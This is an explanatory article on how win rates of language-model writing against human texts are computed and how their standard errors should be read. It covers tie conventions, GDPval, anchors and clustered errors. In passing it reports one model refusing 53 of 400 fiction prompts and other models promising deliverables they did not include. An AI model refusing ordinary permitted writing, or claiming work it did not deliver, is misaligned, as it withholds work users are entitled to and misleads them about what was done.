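# Win rates of language-model writing against human-written texts: what the standard error supports and what it does not

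## What a win rate against a human text measures and how it is computed

A win rate is a score for the writing of a language model, a program that produces text in reply to an instruction. Researchers take many prompts for which a person has written a text, have the model write one for each, and ask a judge which of the two is better. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge picks the model's text. At 50%, the judge prefers the model's text as often as the person's. Researchers often report a second number, as in "60% ± 3.3", which is usually the standard error. This is roughly how far the win rate may be from its long-run value because of which prompts happened to be used.

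An *item* is a prompt and the texts written for it. For example, an item might contain a prompt for a 500-word story about a lighthouse keeper's last shift, a story by a human author (the *human reference*) and a story by the model. A *judge*, either a person or another language model instructed to compare the two stories, picks the better one or calls a tie. The item scores 1 if the model's text wins, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it loses. The *win rate* is the average score across all items.

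Evaluators can ask for a preference instead of a mark out of ten because two readers can disagree about what a 7 means and still agree about which of two stories is better. Lech Mazur's benchmark for short fiction (a benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models) has switched from marks to preferences. Models write stories around ten assigned elements. A panel of language models used to mark each story from 0 to 10, and its successors compare two stories at a time. The result of a comparison has meaning only in relation to the opponent, so the newer ratings cannot be combined with the old marks. For this reason, *Lech Mazur Writing*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks, stops at the marks of August 2025.

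In an early and influential use of human texts as the opponent, OpenAI in 2020 trained models to summarise Reddit posts and scored them by how often people preferred the model's summary to one written by a person. Later benchmarks computed the win rate in the same way but against a different opponent. AlpacaEval, for example, used a fixed baseline text from another model and reported a standard error with the win rate. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, call such a baseline an "anchor" and explain that its appeal is that it requires fewer comparisons. Comparing 22 models with one anchor on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark, took them 16,500 comparisons per judge, while comparing every model with every other took 173,250.

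OpenAI again used human work as the comparison in *GDPval*, a benchmark of professional work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected tasks from 44 occupations, each with a piece of work by an expert in that occupation. Other experts in the same field ranked the expert's work and a model's without being told which was which. Much of the work is slides and spreadsheets, so GDPval is not a test of prose, but it is a prominent example of a win rate against people. OpenAI has published its results under several conventions.

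### From verdicts to a win rate

The computation starts with one prompt. The judge reads the model's text first and the human reference second, and gives a verdict: 1 for the model, 0 for the human, 0.5 for a tie. Then the judge reads the same two texts in the opposite order and gives a second verdict. The average of the two is the item score. The second showing is there because a judge may lean towards whichever text comes first (or second). Finally the researcher averages the item scores over all items:

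$$s_i = \frac{v_i^{\text{model first}} + v_i^{\text{human first}}}{2}, \qquad W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

Here $v$ is a verdict, $s_i$ is the score of item $i$, $n$ is the number of items and $W$ is the win rate. If every item is a win, tie or loss, $W$ is the number of wins plus half the number of ties, divided by $n$. An item scores 0.25 or 0.75 when the judge calls a tie in one order and picks a side in the other.

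Suppose two systems, A and B, write for the same 200 prompts, and a judge compares each of their texts with the same human references. These are invented numbers:

| | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 110 | 20 | 70 | (110 + 10) / 200 = 60% |
| System B | 98 | 16 | 86 | (98 + 8) / 200 = 53% |

Showing both orders removes the advantage of position, but it does not make a bad judge good. A judge who always picks the first text gives every item one verdict of 1 and one of 0, so every item scores 0.5 and the win rate is exactly 50%. This looks like a tie between the model and the human authors, but the verdicts give no information about either one's writing. It is therefore worth publishing how many of the half points come from a judge calling a tie and how many from a judge picking a different text when the order was reversed.

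Averaging within an item also matters when there are more than two verdicts. For the GDPval results, Patwardhan and colleagues drew three outputs from each model for each task and had three experts grade each output. That makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model, but still only 220 items. Averaging within each task gives every task the same weight, however many verdicts it has. If one prompt has nine verdicts, all wins, and another has three, all losses, then pooling the verdicts gives 75% and averaging by item gives 50%. With equal numbers of verdicts per item, the two methods give the same win rate but can give very different estimates of its error.

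A win rate also depends on the unit being counted. Patwardhan and colleagues report that 47.6% of the deliverables by Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in their comparison, won or tied against the expert's. In the next sentence, they write that models matched or beat the experts in "just over half the tasks". Both figures can be right only if they measure different things.

### What the error figure means

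The 200 prompts are a sample, and with another 200 of the same kind, system A would have won a few more or a few fewer. The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate, here the win rate, and the average estimate researchers would get if they repeated the same sampling many times. For system A it is about 3.3 percentage points, calculated from the number of prompts and the spread of their scores.

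A *95% confidence interval* is a range calculated from the estimate and its standard error. If the study were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the long-run value. In large samples, the interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This gives about 53.6% to 66.4% for A and, with a standard error of about 3.4 points, about 46.4% to 59.6% for B.

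A difference is *statistically significant* at the usual 5% level if a gap at least that large would occur in fewer than 5 of 100 repetitions when the true difference was zero. System A's 60% differs significantly from 50%, but System B's 53% does not, because its interval includes 50%. These two results don't establish whether A is better than B. That comparison requires the standard error of the difference between their win rates, which neither system's own standard error gives.

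A statistically significant win rate can reflect a small advantage. A win rate of 51% on 20,000 prompts would be nearly three standard errors above 50%, but hardly any reader would notice the difference.

The words "the same sampling" in the definition matter because a standard error over prompts describes how the win rate would vary with new prompts, the same judge and human texts from the same source. If the judge favors long texts and the model writes long ones, the model gets extra wins in every repetition. Adding prompts shrinks the standard error, but the win rate still converges to a value that is too high.

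### Ties

Counting a tie as half a win is a convention. It has the merit of symmetry: the human authors' win rate is 100% minus the model's, so 50% means parity. Other conventions are in use, and they give different headlines for identical verdicts. Applied to the invented example:

| Convention | Calculation | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties count half | (wins + ½ ties) / all items | 60.0% | 53.0% |
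| Ties dropped | wins / (wins + losses) | 61.1% | 53.3% |
| Wins or ties | (wins + ties) / all items | 65.0% | 57.0% |
| Clear wins | wins / all items | 55.0% | 49.0% |

System B's win rate is above 50% on three of these lines and below 50% on the fourth. Dropping ties changes little here because ties are few and the scores are close to even, but it always moves the win rate further from 50% and leaves only the items on which the judge picked a winner.

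A "wins or ties" rate counts every tie in the model's favor, so parity falls above 50% whenever there are ties. If two equally good writers tie on a fifth of the prompts and split the rest evenly, each wins or ties 60% of the time. The rate is a fair measure of how often the model's work is at least as good as the human's, but a reader who compares that 60% with 50% will wrongly conclude that the model is ahead.

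GDPval shows how much this can matter. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* reported results under three headings for two versions of GPT‑5.2 and for the older GPT-5. The last two columns below are calculated from the first two.

| | Wins or ties | Clear wins | "No ties" | Ties as half | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 35.5% | 37.1% | 37.2% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 70.9% | 49.8% | 61.0% | 60.4% | 63.1% |
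| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 60.0% | 67.6% | 67.1% | 69.8% |

GPT-5.2 Thinking clearly won 49.8% of its comparisons and tied another 21.1%, so it won or tied 70.9%. By the same measure, the professionals won or tied 50.2% of the time against the model. If ties count as half a win, the model scores about 60%, which is a real lead over the professionals but a much smaller one than 70.9% suggests if readers take 50% to mean parity. For all three models, the "no ties" figures are within 0.7 points of the figures that count ties as half, as one would expect if graders who had to pick a side split their ties about evenly.

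The convention also changes how far apart the models look. The gap between Thinking and Pro is 3.2 points on wins or ties but 10.2 points on clear wins. Pro had more clear wins but fewer ties. The choice of convention barely matters for GPT-5, because only about 3% of its comparisons were ties. Since the share of ties varies by model, converting a win rate from one convention to another requires that model's number of ties.

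Some reports still lead with the rate of wins or ties but no longer publish the breakdown. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reported rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its comparison table has no row for clear wins. If GPT-5.5 tied as often as GPT-5.2 Thinking did, its win rate with ties counted as half would be about 74%; if it never tied, the rate would be 84.9%. Both figures are well above parity, so the choice of convention does not change the conclusion that graders preferred this model's work to the experts'. It does change the model's effective loss rate, which is about one comparison in four at 74% and one in seven at 84.9%.

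Epoch AI's default GDPval chart shows the win rate, but the public leaderboard that supplies its data also has a wins-plus-ties rate. The same model can therefore have quite different GDPval scores on different websites. By July 2026, Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess, were also in circulation. The launch table in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists them for a variant of the benchmark called GDPval-AA v2. An Elo rating places competitors relative to one another, so GPT-5.6 Sol's 1,747.8 does not by itself give the share of tasks on which the model beats a professional.

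### Missing outputs

Sometimes the model refuses the prompt, runs out of time or returns an empty file, so there is no text to judge. The researcher then has to decide how to handle the item, and that decision can affect the win rate more than the treatment of ties does.

In an April 2026 run of Mazur's fiction benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 53 of the 400 story prompts. The published rating uses only completed stories, and a mark beside the model's name indicates that some are missing. The benchmark compares models with each other, not with human authors, but the same arithmetic applies to a win rate against human texts. A model with the same refusals and a 60% win rate on the 347 prompts it answered would have the equivalent of about 208 wins. Its win rate over all 400 prompts would be 52% if refusals counted as losses and 58.7% if they counted as ties.

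Whether to include refusals in the win rate depends on what the rate is for. Someone who wants to know how good the model's stories are when it writes them can reasonably leave refusals out. But for someone deciding whether to rely on the model for a magazine, a refusal is worse than a mediocre story, and they would get nothing on 13% of commissions. GDPval is closer to the second view in practice. Patwardhan and colleagues found that responses from Gemini and Grok frequently promised a deliverable that was missing, and they list this among the reasons experts preferred the human's work.

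Leaving refusals out creates a less obvious problem, because models do not refuse at random. If a model refuses the prompts about violence or sex, its win rate describes only its performance on the milder prompts that remain, and is not directly comparable with the win rate of a model that answered everything. A fair comparison either scores both models on the prompts that both answered or counts refusals against the model that made them. If the researcher adds one line reporting the number of missing outputs and the rule for scoring them, a reader can work out the win rate under the alternative rule.

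### How often, not by how much

A win rate counts a slight win and a clear win equally, as 1, although judges often report the margin too. In the Arena-Hard comparisons by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, the judge answers on a five-step scale from −2 (a clear loss) through 0 (a tie) to 2 (a clear win). To compute a win rate, they convert negative scores to 0, ties to 0.5 and positive scores to 1, which discards the margins. A model that wins slightly on 60 prompts out of 100 and loses clearly on the other 40 has a win rate of 60%, but its average margin is (60 × 1 − 40 × 2) / 100 = −0.2, which favors the human. Both numbers are correct, but an editor who had to choose one author for every piece might well prefer the human.

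GDPval provides some evidence on the margins of loss. Patwardhan and colleagues took a subset of the tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the expert and asked other experts how bad the losing work was. The most common answer was that it was acceptable but weaker than the human's. Experts judged the work bad or catastrophic in about 29% of the ratings, and catastrophic in roughly 3%. In another 23%, they disagreed with the original grader and preferred the model's work. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so if the subset is typical of those losses, about 18% of its output (29% of 61%) was unfit for use.

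That is far from what a win rate of 39% suggests, and it is easy to mistake work that did not win for work that was no good. The paper's estimate of the time a professional could save makes a similar mistake. In the simplest scenario, the professional has the model try once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand whenever the model's work would have lost to an expert's. GPT-5 then speeds up the work by a factor of only 1.12. A professional willing to accept work that was adequate, though not as good as an expert's, would save more time. Catastrophic errors would reduce the benefit, and the authors note that their estimate leaves out the consequences of such errors.

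A win rate of 60% also fits very different patterns across prompts. The model might be clearly better on 60% of them and clearly worse on the rest, perhaps strong on essays and weak on dialogue. Or it might be slightly better on every prompt, with a judge who notices the difference only a little more often than chance. Distinguishing these cases requires more than one verdict per item, because repeated verdicts on the same item would agree in the first case and vary in the second.

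Each item in the example has a single human text, so the 60% win rate depends on who wrote those texts and under what conditions. It does not mean that the model writes better than 60% of writers. The same 200 outputs from system A could score 85% against hurried amateurs and 30% against prize-winning novelists, with similar standard errors.

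## Choosing the prompts and the human texts

The social media site X lets volunteers write short corrections, called Community Notes, under misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note, and X shows it publicly once people who usually disagree find it helpful. For three months from November 2025, Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, had a language model write notes too. X published 13.1% of the model's notes, a higher rate than about 85% of the human writers achieved, but it published 18.0% of the human notes on the same posts. The model can do better than most volunteers and still fall below their combined rate if the most successful volunteers write a large share of the notes.

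"Beats human writing" always means beating particular texts, which particular people wrote for particular prompts.

### Where the prompts come from

A researcher can write the prompts first and ask people to answer them, or start from existing texts and derive prompts from them. The second method is common because it is cheaper and gives access to much better writers. Lin, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *WebNovelBench*, had a model turn chapters of Chinese web novels into lists of characters, plot points and scenes, from which other models wrote their own versions. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LitReview Arena*, extracted a topic from each of many well-cited survey papers and asked models to review the literature on it. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) split stories in two to compare the author's continuation with the model's.

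When the prompt is written after the human text, only the model has followed it. A judge who rewards following the instructions may mark down a novelist for ignoring a list of scenes that the novelist never saw. A synopsis also gives the model the plot, which the novelist had to invent, so a win shows at most that the model can write up a given story well.

The need for a human text also limits which prompts a study can use. Li and Bakker's model wrote notes on 1,597 posts, but people had written notes on only 814 of them. Of the posts that only people wrote notes on, 35% were text only, compared with 16% to 20% of the posts the model wrote on. The model also skipped posts it judged not to need a note, but people later wrote notes on 39% of them. A comparison on the shared posts is fair, but its result doesn't extend to posts that only people or only the model wrote about.

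### Who wrote the human texts

The cheapest human texts are those that amateurs have already put online, such as Reddit stories or Community Notes. Winning against them shows that the model writes better than the unpaid people who write there, which may be what someone running such a site wants to know. But nobody controls how these texts are written, so one author might spend ten minutes and another a week. If the researcher keeps only the posts with the most votes, the model is compared with the best of many human attempts, while it usually gets only one attempt itself.

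Paid writers give the researcher more control, because they can answer the same prompt as the model at the same length. No model can have memorised a text written after its training ended. The writers might be experienced professionals, as in GDPval, or graduates of writing programmes imitating famous authors, as in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025). But a writer with an hour and a small flat fee is much easier to beat than the same writer with a week and a prize to win. Some writers may also use a chatbot without saying so, which would make the human reference partly a model's text.

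Few studies report these conditions. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmarks in a neighbouring field, models that interpret images and text together. Of these, 49 report a human baseline, and only one of the 49 states a time limit for participants. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risks, requires developers to state at least how much time participants had and what resources they could use, on the grounds that poorly prepared or poorly motivated participants produce an artificially low baseline. The same reasoning applies when the baseline is a set of human-written short stories.

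Wins against published authors are the most impressive, but their texts have usually been edited, and an excerpt may depend on chapters the judge hasn't read. Memorisation is a more serious problem. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) recovered long, nearly word-for-word parts of copyrighted books from four commercial models. A model that saw the reference text in training may reproduce pieces of it, and a model acting as judge may recognise a celebrated text and prefer it for that reason. The first effect raises the win rate and the second lowers it, so it is hard to say which way the overall error goes. Texts that were published after the models' training ended, or never published, avoid both effects.

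Sections of real papers test expository writing in which the content is largely fixed. *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), for example, compares the original introductions of 60 papers with generated ones for the same papers. The researchers who wrote the originals did the work they describe and often revised the text over months, while the model has only the material it is given. But papers come with an unusually good record of their quality. *LLM-REVal* (2025) compares generated papers with 100 human ones, of which 41 had been accepted at a conference (average review score 6.46) and 59 rejected (average 4.68). These figures show roughly how strong the human papers were.

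Even a clear result is hard to interpret without details about the human texts. Zhao and colleagues had researchers compare literature reviews by models with human drafts. The models won 208 of the 904 comparisons that had a winner, or 23.0%. This figure pools models of very different strength, of which GPT-5.2 was the best. Zhao and colleagues do not say who wrote the human drafts or how long they were. A 23% win rate might be respectable if the drafts came from the well-cited surveys that supplied the topics, but it would be poor if they were written hastily for the study.

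### A baseline for a claim or an opponent for a ranking

Patwardhan and colleagues wanted to compare models with professionals, so they used work by professionals with an average of 14 years of experience. When the question is about a particular kind of writer, that kind of writer is the natural baseline, and a lopsided result, such as a model winning 95% of the time, is still the answer.

Ranking ten systems is a different job. A human text that all ten beat adds one win to each of them and says nothing about their order, and neither does a text that none of them beats. If a share $p$ of the systems beats a given text and there are no ties, then the chance that two systems picked at random get different scores on it is about

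$$2p(1-p)$$

This is 50% when half the systems beat the text, 18% when nine in ten do, and under 10% when 95% do.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how much the choice of opponent matters, using models as the opponents. They used the 750 Arena-Hard prompts, of which 500 are problems in areas such as software, mathematics and logic and 250 are creative writing. Five judge models compared every pair of 22 models on every prompt, for a total of 866,250 comparisons. For each judge, the researchers ranked the models from all the comparisons and used that ranking as the reference. They then ranked the models again using only the comparisons with one fixed opponent, called the anchor, and repeated this with each of the 22 models as the anchor.

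They scored the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the rankings put every pair of models in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in opposite orders. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best anchor was Gemma 3 27B, a model of middling strength, with a tau of 0.957. The worst was o3, the strongest of the 22 models, with 0.818. Of the 231 pairs of models, the rankings disagreed on the order of 5 with Gemma 3 27B as the anchor and 21 with o3.

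Agreement was highest with anchors of middling strength and lowest with the strongest and weakest. The order of the anchors varied by judge, but o3 came last under all five. The same pattern appeared when the rankings were compared with Chatbot Arena's, which is based on people's votes. Agreement with that ranking differed by 0.18 to 0.31 between the best and worst anchors, depending on the judge. Without an anchor, it differed by 0.18 between the best and worst judges. Researchers tend to put far more effort into choosing the judge than into choosing the anchor.

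The model o3 made a poor anchor because it beat every rival on about 500 of the 750 prompts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call an item *informative* for two systems if the two get different verdicts against the anchor. Averaged over all pairs of systems, 45% of items were informative with o3 as the anchor and 61% with o3 Mini, the highest share. These shares overstate how many items help a win rate separate two systems, because they treat a slight loss and a clear loss as different verdicts, while a win rate scores both as 0. With o3 as the anchor, every system would score 0 on those 500 or so prompts, so at most about a third of the items would be informative for a win rate.

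Don-Yehiya and colleagues also calculated how many prompts a comparison needs. The first column below is the share of informative items on which the better system does better. The other columns give the number of items needed for an 80% chance of detecting that advantage in a one-sided test at the 5% level, which looks for an advantage in one direction only.

| Share won by the better system | Informative items needed | All items, if 61% are informative | All items, if 45% are informative |
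|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |
| 75% | 23 | 38 | 52 |

In the first row, with the best anchor, one system does better on about 34% of prompts, the other does better on about 27%, and the remaining 39% show no difference. Detecting this difference with a one-sided test takes 1,012 prompts, more than Arena-Hard has. By the same calculation, a two-sided test, which allows for either system being better, needs about 783 informative items, or between 1,284 and 1,740 items in all. With an average anchor, using the margins of victory reduced the requirement for the one-sided test from 1,143 prompts to 930.

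They advise using an anchor for a ranking only when there is no better option. If there is a natural opponent, researchers should compare each system with it and draw no conclusions about the systems' order. With two or three systems, researchers can compare every pair. For a longer leaderboard, they should choose an anchor of middling strength and report its share of informative items. A small trial is enough to avoid the worst anchors, since trials with a handful of models and ten prompts reliably identified the strongest and weakest anchors as the least informative.

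All 22 anchors were models, so applying these results to human references is an inference. The arithmetic carries over, since an opponent that always wins produces identical scores whoever wrote its texts. The curve may not carry over, because one model writes at a fairly steady level, while a set of human texts can mix very weak writing with very strong. If beginners wrote half the references and every system beats them, and fine novelists wrote the other half and no system beats them, every system scores exactly 50%. That average looks ideal for a ranking, but none of the items helps to rank the systems. It is safer to count the items on which the systems' scores differ than to trust an average near 50%.

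Human references also become less useful for ranking models as the models improve. Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that a good anchor has to get stronger along with the models it ranks, which a fixed set of human texts can't do. In GDPval, the experts' work is still the right baseline for a claim about experts, but it separates the leading models less well now that those models win or tie most of their comparisons with it.

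### One human text, several or thousands

Most studies use one human text per prompt, so the score for an item depends partly on how well the author happened to write that text. These differences average out over many prompts and many authors, but if only a few people wrote all the human texts, the standard error has to account for the small number of authors.

With several human texts per prompt, the researcher can average the model's results against them, so each item's score depends less on luck. Beating the best of them is a much harder test. A model exactly as good as three human authors would beat each of them half the time but would write the best of the four texts only a quarter of the time. Where no human text matches the prompt exactly, researchers can draw references at random from texts on the same topic. *CLIN* (2026), which presents a framework for judging creativity in short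 Persian literary texts, did this three times and averaged the results.

When some items have more human texts than others, the choice of weighting can move the win rate from one side of 50% to the other. Li and Bakker paired a model's notes with human notes on 606 posts. Some posts had several human notes and others only one, which gave 1,020 pairs. In each pair, the note with the higher helpfulness score on the platform won. The model won 52.3% of pairs (95% confidence interval 49.2% to 55.3%), but 46.4% (42.8% to 50.1%) when each post counted equally. The model evidently did better on posts with many human notes, which count for more in the first figure. The second figure follows the rule of averaging within each item first, so it describes the typical post rather than the typical pair of notes.

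The human notes also usually had more time to collect ratings. X let the model see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The human notes collected a median of 51 ratings and the model's 22, and X's formula lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the model's notes averaged slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18.

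A third design drops the matched text and places the model within a whole population of human works. For WebNovelBench, Lin and colleagues collected 4,000 Chinese web novels from 2013 to 2020, each with more than 10,000 readers, and left out the authors with the fewest works. A judge model, DeepSeek-V3, marked them from 1 to 5 on eight qualities such as dialogue and sensory detail, and a weighted sum gave each novel a single score. The models then wrote from synopses of chapters from 100 of the novels, one from each percentile of the ranking, and the same judge marked the results. A model's final score is its average percentile:

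$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} F(s_m)$$

Here $s_m$ is the score of the model's $m$-th text, $M$ is the number of texts, and $F(s)$ is the share of human novels that score $s$ or lower. The measure is close to a win rate against a novel drawn at random from the collection, with ties counted in the model's favor. It is useful because the opponents cover a wide range of quality and the reader knows that range.

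Ten of the 24 models scored above the 96th percentile, and the best, Qwen3-235B, reached 99.9. These scores don't show that the models write better than nearly all web novelists, because the models' instructions listed the eight qualities that the judge would mark, while the novelists were writing for readers and had no such list. Some of the criteria reward sheer quantity, such as the number of sensory descriptions. The synopses also kept the characters' names, so a model could have recognised a popular novel from its training data.

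Lin and colleagues checked the judge against three human annotators, whose rankings agreed closely with the judge's (an average correlation of 0.93). But the annotators ranked models only against each other, not against novelists, so the check supports the order of the models but not their percentiles among human writers, which depend on DeepSeek-V3's marks. Those marks put 25 winners of the Mao Dun Literature Prize, a leading Chinese award, near the top, which is some evidence that the judge recognises good human writing. A more direct test would give web novelists the same synopses and the same eight criteria, and ask readers to choose between their chapters and the models'.

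## The standard error over prompts

System A's win rate of 60% has a standard error of about 3.3 points. The calculation uses only the 200 item scores and an assumption about where the prompts came from. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) assumes that the questions in a test are independent random draws from a much larger population that nobody sees in full. Anthropic's plain-language summary of the paper, *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), calls this population the "question universe". The long-run win rate is the average over that universe.

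Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of item scores in the population, meaning their average squared distance from the long-run win rate. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the total of $n$ scores has variance $n\sigma^2$. The win rate is that total divided by $n$. Dividing a quantity by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$, which leaves $\sigma^2/n$, and the standard error is the square root. Nobody knows $\sigma^2$, so the researcher estimates it from the scores:

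$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - W)^2}$$

The divisor is $n-1$ because scores lie slightly closer to their own average than to the long-run one.

System A's 110 wins each lie 0.4 above its win rate of 0.6, its 20 ties 0.1 below it and its 70 losses 0.6 below it. The squared distances add up to 17.6 + 0.2 + 25.2 = 43. Dividing by 199 gives a variance of 0.216, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, 0.465. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of prompts, 200, gives a standard error of 0.033. The average of many independent scores roughly follows a normal distribution (the *central limit theorem*), so the 95% interval is 0.6 plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 0.536 to 0.664. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts.

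When there are no ties, the formula reduces to almost exactly $\sqrt{W(1-W)/n}$. For System A, this shortcut gives 3.5 points instead of 3.3 because it treats every item as a full win or loss. Miller points out that Meta's Llama 3 report used the shortcut for fractional scores too, which tends to make the intervals too wide.

The assumption of random draws rarely holds exactly. Researchers choose prompts by hand or use those that already have a human text. If they draw 200 prompts at random from a writing forum, the interval supports a claim about that forum's prompts. If they invent 200 prompts themselves, it is hard to say what population those prompts represent. A publisher that needs only 200 particular blurbs doesn't have to generalize beyond them. Wang (2025) notes in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that someone who cares only about a fixed set of questions needs to allow only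 for the randomness in the model's answers.

### Averaging before computing the error

The judge reads each pair of texts in both orders, so System A has 400 verdicts on 200 prompts. The sample size in the formula is still 200, because judging a pair twice adds no prompts. If the two verdicts on each pair always agree, using 400 gives a standard error of 2.3 points instead of 3.3. The mistake grows with the number of verdicts per prompt. GDPval has nine per task, and if all nine always agreed, treating its 1,980 verdicts as independent would make the standard error a third of its proper size.

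Verdicts on the same item agree only some of the time, but averaging within each item first and then applying the formula to the item scores gives the right standard error however often they agree. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which studies model behaviour rather than writing, follows this rule. One set of its measurements had 670 judged responses per condition but only 52 prompts, so the paper calculates the intervals from 52, which makes them about 3.6 times as wide as intervals from 670. It describes this as a cautious bound, because a more exact calculation requires saving every individual verdict, which had not been done.

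A judge who always picks the first text gives every item 0.5, so the scores have no spread and the standard error is zero. The result, 50% ± 0, is meaningless but looks perfectly precise.

### Items that share an author

Averaging deals with several verdicts on one item, but separate items can resemble each other too. If one weak author wrote 40 of the human references, the model will win most of those 40, and they reveal less about human authors in general than 40 texts by 40 people would. Several excerpts from one novel raise the same problem, as do several prompts built from one template. Such a group is a *cluster*. Miller recommends a *clustered standard error*, which adds a term to the ordinary one:

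$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{\text{pairs } (i,j) \text{ in the same cluster}}(s_i-W)(s_j-W)}$$

Each term in the sum is the product of two scores' differences from the win rate, with one term for each pair of items in the same cluster. The product is positive when both scores are on the same side of the win rate and negative when they are on opposite sides. If the scores within a cluster are uncorrelated, the products roughly cancel and the standard error barely changes. If the scores within each cluster are identical, each cluster counts as a single observation.

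Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. In DROP and RACE-H, several questions are about the same passage. MGSM has the same maths questions in ten languages.

| Test | Questions per cluster (average) | Ordinary error | Clustered error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 16 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 10 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

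If a standard error is three times too small, much of the noise will look like real findings. However, none of these tests involves writing, and the size of the correction depends on how similar the items in a cluster are.

When all clusters have the same number of items, $m$, a simpler formula gives nearly the same result:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} \approx SE \times \sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

The correlation $\rho$ is the share of the variance in item scores that comes from differences between clusters. Suppose five authors wrote System A's 200 human references, 40 each, and $\rho$ is 0.05. The variance of the win rate grows by a factor of 1 + 39 × 0.05 = 2.95, and its standard error grows from 0.033 to about 0.056. The 200 items give about as much precision as 68 independent ones. The usual 95% interval is now 49% to 71%, which includes parity.

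Even with a correlation of 0.05, the model's long-run win rates against individual authors would typically differ from the average by about 10 points, because 5% of System A's variance of 0.216 is about 0.011, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.10. Differences of that size are plausible for human writers.

Spreading the same 200 texts over more authors removes most of the damage:

| Authors | Texts each | Variance multiplied by | Standard error |
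|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 2.95 | 5.6 points |
| 20 | 10 | 1.45 | 4.0 points |
| 40 | 5 | 1.20 | 3.6 points |
| 100 | 2 | 1.05 | 3.4 points |
| 200 | 1 | 1.00 | 3.3 points |

Asking the same five authors for more texts helps much less. Even with unlimited prompts, the standard error would stay at about 4.6 points, because the study would still have only five authors.

All this assumes that the claim is about authors in general. A company that wants to know whether a model beats its own five copywriters has the whole population in its sample. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) uses a variance formula from survey statistics that multiplies the variance between clusters (here, authors) by the share of available clusters that the study left out. For the company, that share is zero.

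### Five clusters are too few

The standard error of 5.6 points above depends on an assumed correlation. A real study has to estimate the differences between authors from its own data. Suppose System A scores 30, 27, 25, 20.5 and 17.5 out of 40 against the five authors, again 120 out of 200 in total. The five win rates range from 75% to about 44%, with a standard deviation of 12.5 points. Dividing that by the square root of five gives the same standard error of 5.6 points.

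A standard deviation calculated from five numbers is very uncertain, so an interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side is too narrow. The usual solution is to replace 1.96 with a larger multiplier from the *t distribution*, which allows for this uncertainty. For five clusters the multiplier is 2.78, which widens the interval to about 44% to 76%. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, warn that even intervals calculated this way are often too narrow when there are few clusters. They argue that no minimum number of clusters is always safe, because 20 can be enough in very favorable cases and 200 can be too few in unfavorable ones.

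Unequal clusters are a common reason for unreliable tests. MacKinnon and colleagues describe an extreme simulation in which one of 201 clusters held half the data. Tests that should have given false positives 5% of the time gave them nearly 50% of the time. An author who wrote half the references could therefore make a study's results unreliable even if it included 200 other authors. A simple check is to recalculate the result without each cluster in turn. In the five-author example, the win rate is 56% without the author the model beat most easily and 64% without the strongest author.

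Qiu measured how often such intervals fail on real tests. In GSM-Symbolic, a maths test, each problem is a variant of a template. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems, varying the number of templates they came from, and checked how often a nominal 95% interval contained the score on the full pool of problems.

| Templates × variants | Actual spread of scores (standard deviation) | Coverage, ignoring templates | Coverage, resampling whole templates |
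|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 points | 51% | 85% |

The intervals that ignored templates kept nearly the same width while the actual spread more than tripled. Resampling whole templates, a method related to the clustered standard error, helped a great deal but was still not enough with ten templates.

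Variants of a maths problem probably resemble each other far more than texts by one author do, and the correlation here was about 0.74. SWE-bench Verified, a coding test whose tasks come from 12 software projects, may be a closer match. Its typical correlation was 0.034, and drawing 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the spread only from 7.1 to 9.0 points. But intervals made by resampling whole projects contained the true score just 53% of the time with two projects, and never with one, because there was no other project to resample.

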